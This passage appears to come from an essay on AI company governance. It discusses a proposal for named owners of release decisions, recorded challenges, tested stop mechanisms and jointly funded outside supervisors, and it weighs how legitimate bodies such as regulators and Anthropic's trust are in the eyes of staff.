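An order from outside may make a hold easier to accept as well as harder to reverse. If the Commission has forbidden a release, telling staff so usually works better than trying to convince them that the hold is justified. Staff may be just as angry, but they'll be angry with the Commission, which doesn't need their labour, instead of with the company.

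### Named owners and tested stops

In October 2026, Rosenbacke and colleagues proposed a first step that a company can take without a new law or anyone's permission. Each company would state publicly who can stop its AI systems and who answers for letting them proceed. A proper statement would name the person who owns the decision, the date the arrangement began and a number that someone else can measure. It would also describe a stop that the company has used or tested under independent observation, or admit that it has done neither.

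Before each important decision, the company would write down who supplied the evidence, who objected and what they said, who decided, and whether anyone could still reverse the decision. The company would add the outcome later. An outside supervisor would read the full record. The public would get a summary that named the decision-maker but not the objectors, so that a junior engineer could object without fear of punishment. A decision-maker who overrode a warning would have to give a written reason.

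Some parts of the proposal would help staff accept a decision, while others mainly show who had the authority to make it.

| Part of the proposal | What it establishes | What it could add to legitimacy |
|---|---|---|
| Named decision owner | Who had authority | Little by itself, though staff know whom to ask for reasons |
| Published map of powers | Who can stop a system, and who can override them | Staff know the rules before a dispute begins |
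| Record of challenge | Who objected before the decision | Voice and reasons, if objectors get an answer |
| Tested stop | Whether an order to stop works | Familiarity, because staff see stops before one seriously harms them |
| Outside supervisor | Who can intervene from outside | Neutrality, if the company doesn't choose or pay the supervisor |

Rosenbacke and colleagues think the most informative number is how many decisions changed after a challenge. That number also matters for legitimacy, because people who lose a decision often doubt that anyone listened. If staff challenged 40 decisions and the company changed six, an engineer who lost would have some evidence that objecting was worthwhile. If it changed none, the record would confirm the suspicion that hearings were for show.

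A drill can show that the equipment for a stop works and that people know their roles, but not that they would obey a stop that delayed a share sale or ended a project they had worked on for two years. Frequent small stops might help more than one impressive drill. In Rosenbacke and colleagues' example, any worker on a Toyota production line can pull a cord to stop the factory, and nobody may punish them for it. Stopping then becomes an ordinary part of the job and moves into what Barnard called the zone of indifference, where people follow orders without questioning them.

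The later steps would give an outsider the power to halt some company actions, first through contracts and then through legislation. Under the contracts, a supervisor with an employee's access to a company's systems could halt a short list of actions, such as a training run above a stated size or the release of a model above a stated level of ability. All participating companies would pay into a fund that covered the supervision, so that none of them paid its own supervisor.

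The supervisor wouldn't have to give way if staff threatened to leave over such a stop, because he or she wouldn't run the company or depend on its success. The company could still refuse to renew the contract, or interpret its exceptions so broadly that they covered everything important. A partner that wanted the model released could press the company to do either. Rosenbacke and colleagues accept that a lasting arrangement needs legislation, and that the theories they draw on don't prove their measures will work.

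### The legitimacy of outside bodies

An outside supervisor depends on staff for information, so staff who consider the supervisor ignorant or biased can answer questions narrowly and volunteer nothing. Supervisors may also hesitate to use their strongest powers. Rosenbacke and colleagues cite Switzerland's financial regulator, which expressed concerns about Credit Suisse for years and used many of its powers, but never the strongest, before the bank collapsed over a weekend in 2023.

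These bodies' right to decide is also open to question. Voters in Delaware and California elect their attorneys general, but most of humanity, which OpenAI promises to benefit, lives elsewhere. Anthropic's trustees choose their own successors, and Fried and Reiter describe guardians of this kind as "agents without principals". Lichtenberg reports that the trustees in October 2026 included Ben Bernanke, the former head of the US central bank, and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist. Mowshowitz considers the trust a good governance body but not an AI safety body. Engineers might trust Bernanke to spot a badly run institution but doubt his judgement about whether a test result justifies holding back a model.

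Trustees could reduce this doubt by explaining how they chose directors and by consulting technical staff before a crisis. Similarly, the EU AI Act allows the Commission to begin a structured dialogue with a company before demanding safeguards or a withdrawal, so the company can respond but cannot block the decision.

Governments may also use their power against safety limits, as the US government did in its dispute with Anthropic over military uses of AI. Many employees at rival companies supported Anthropic's limits. Staff who can resist an outside authority may weaken a justified intervention, but they may also defend one that the authority wants to remove.
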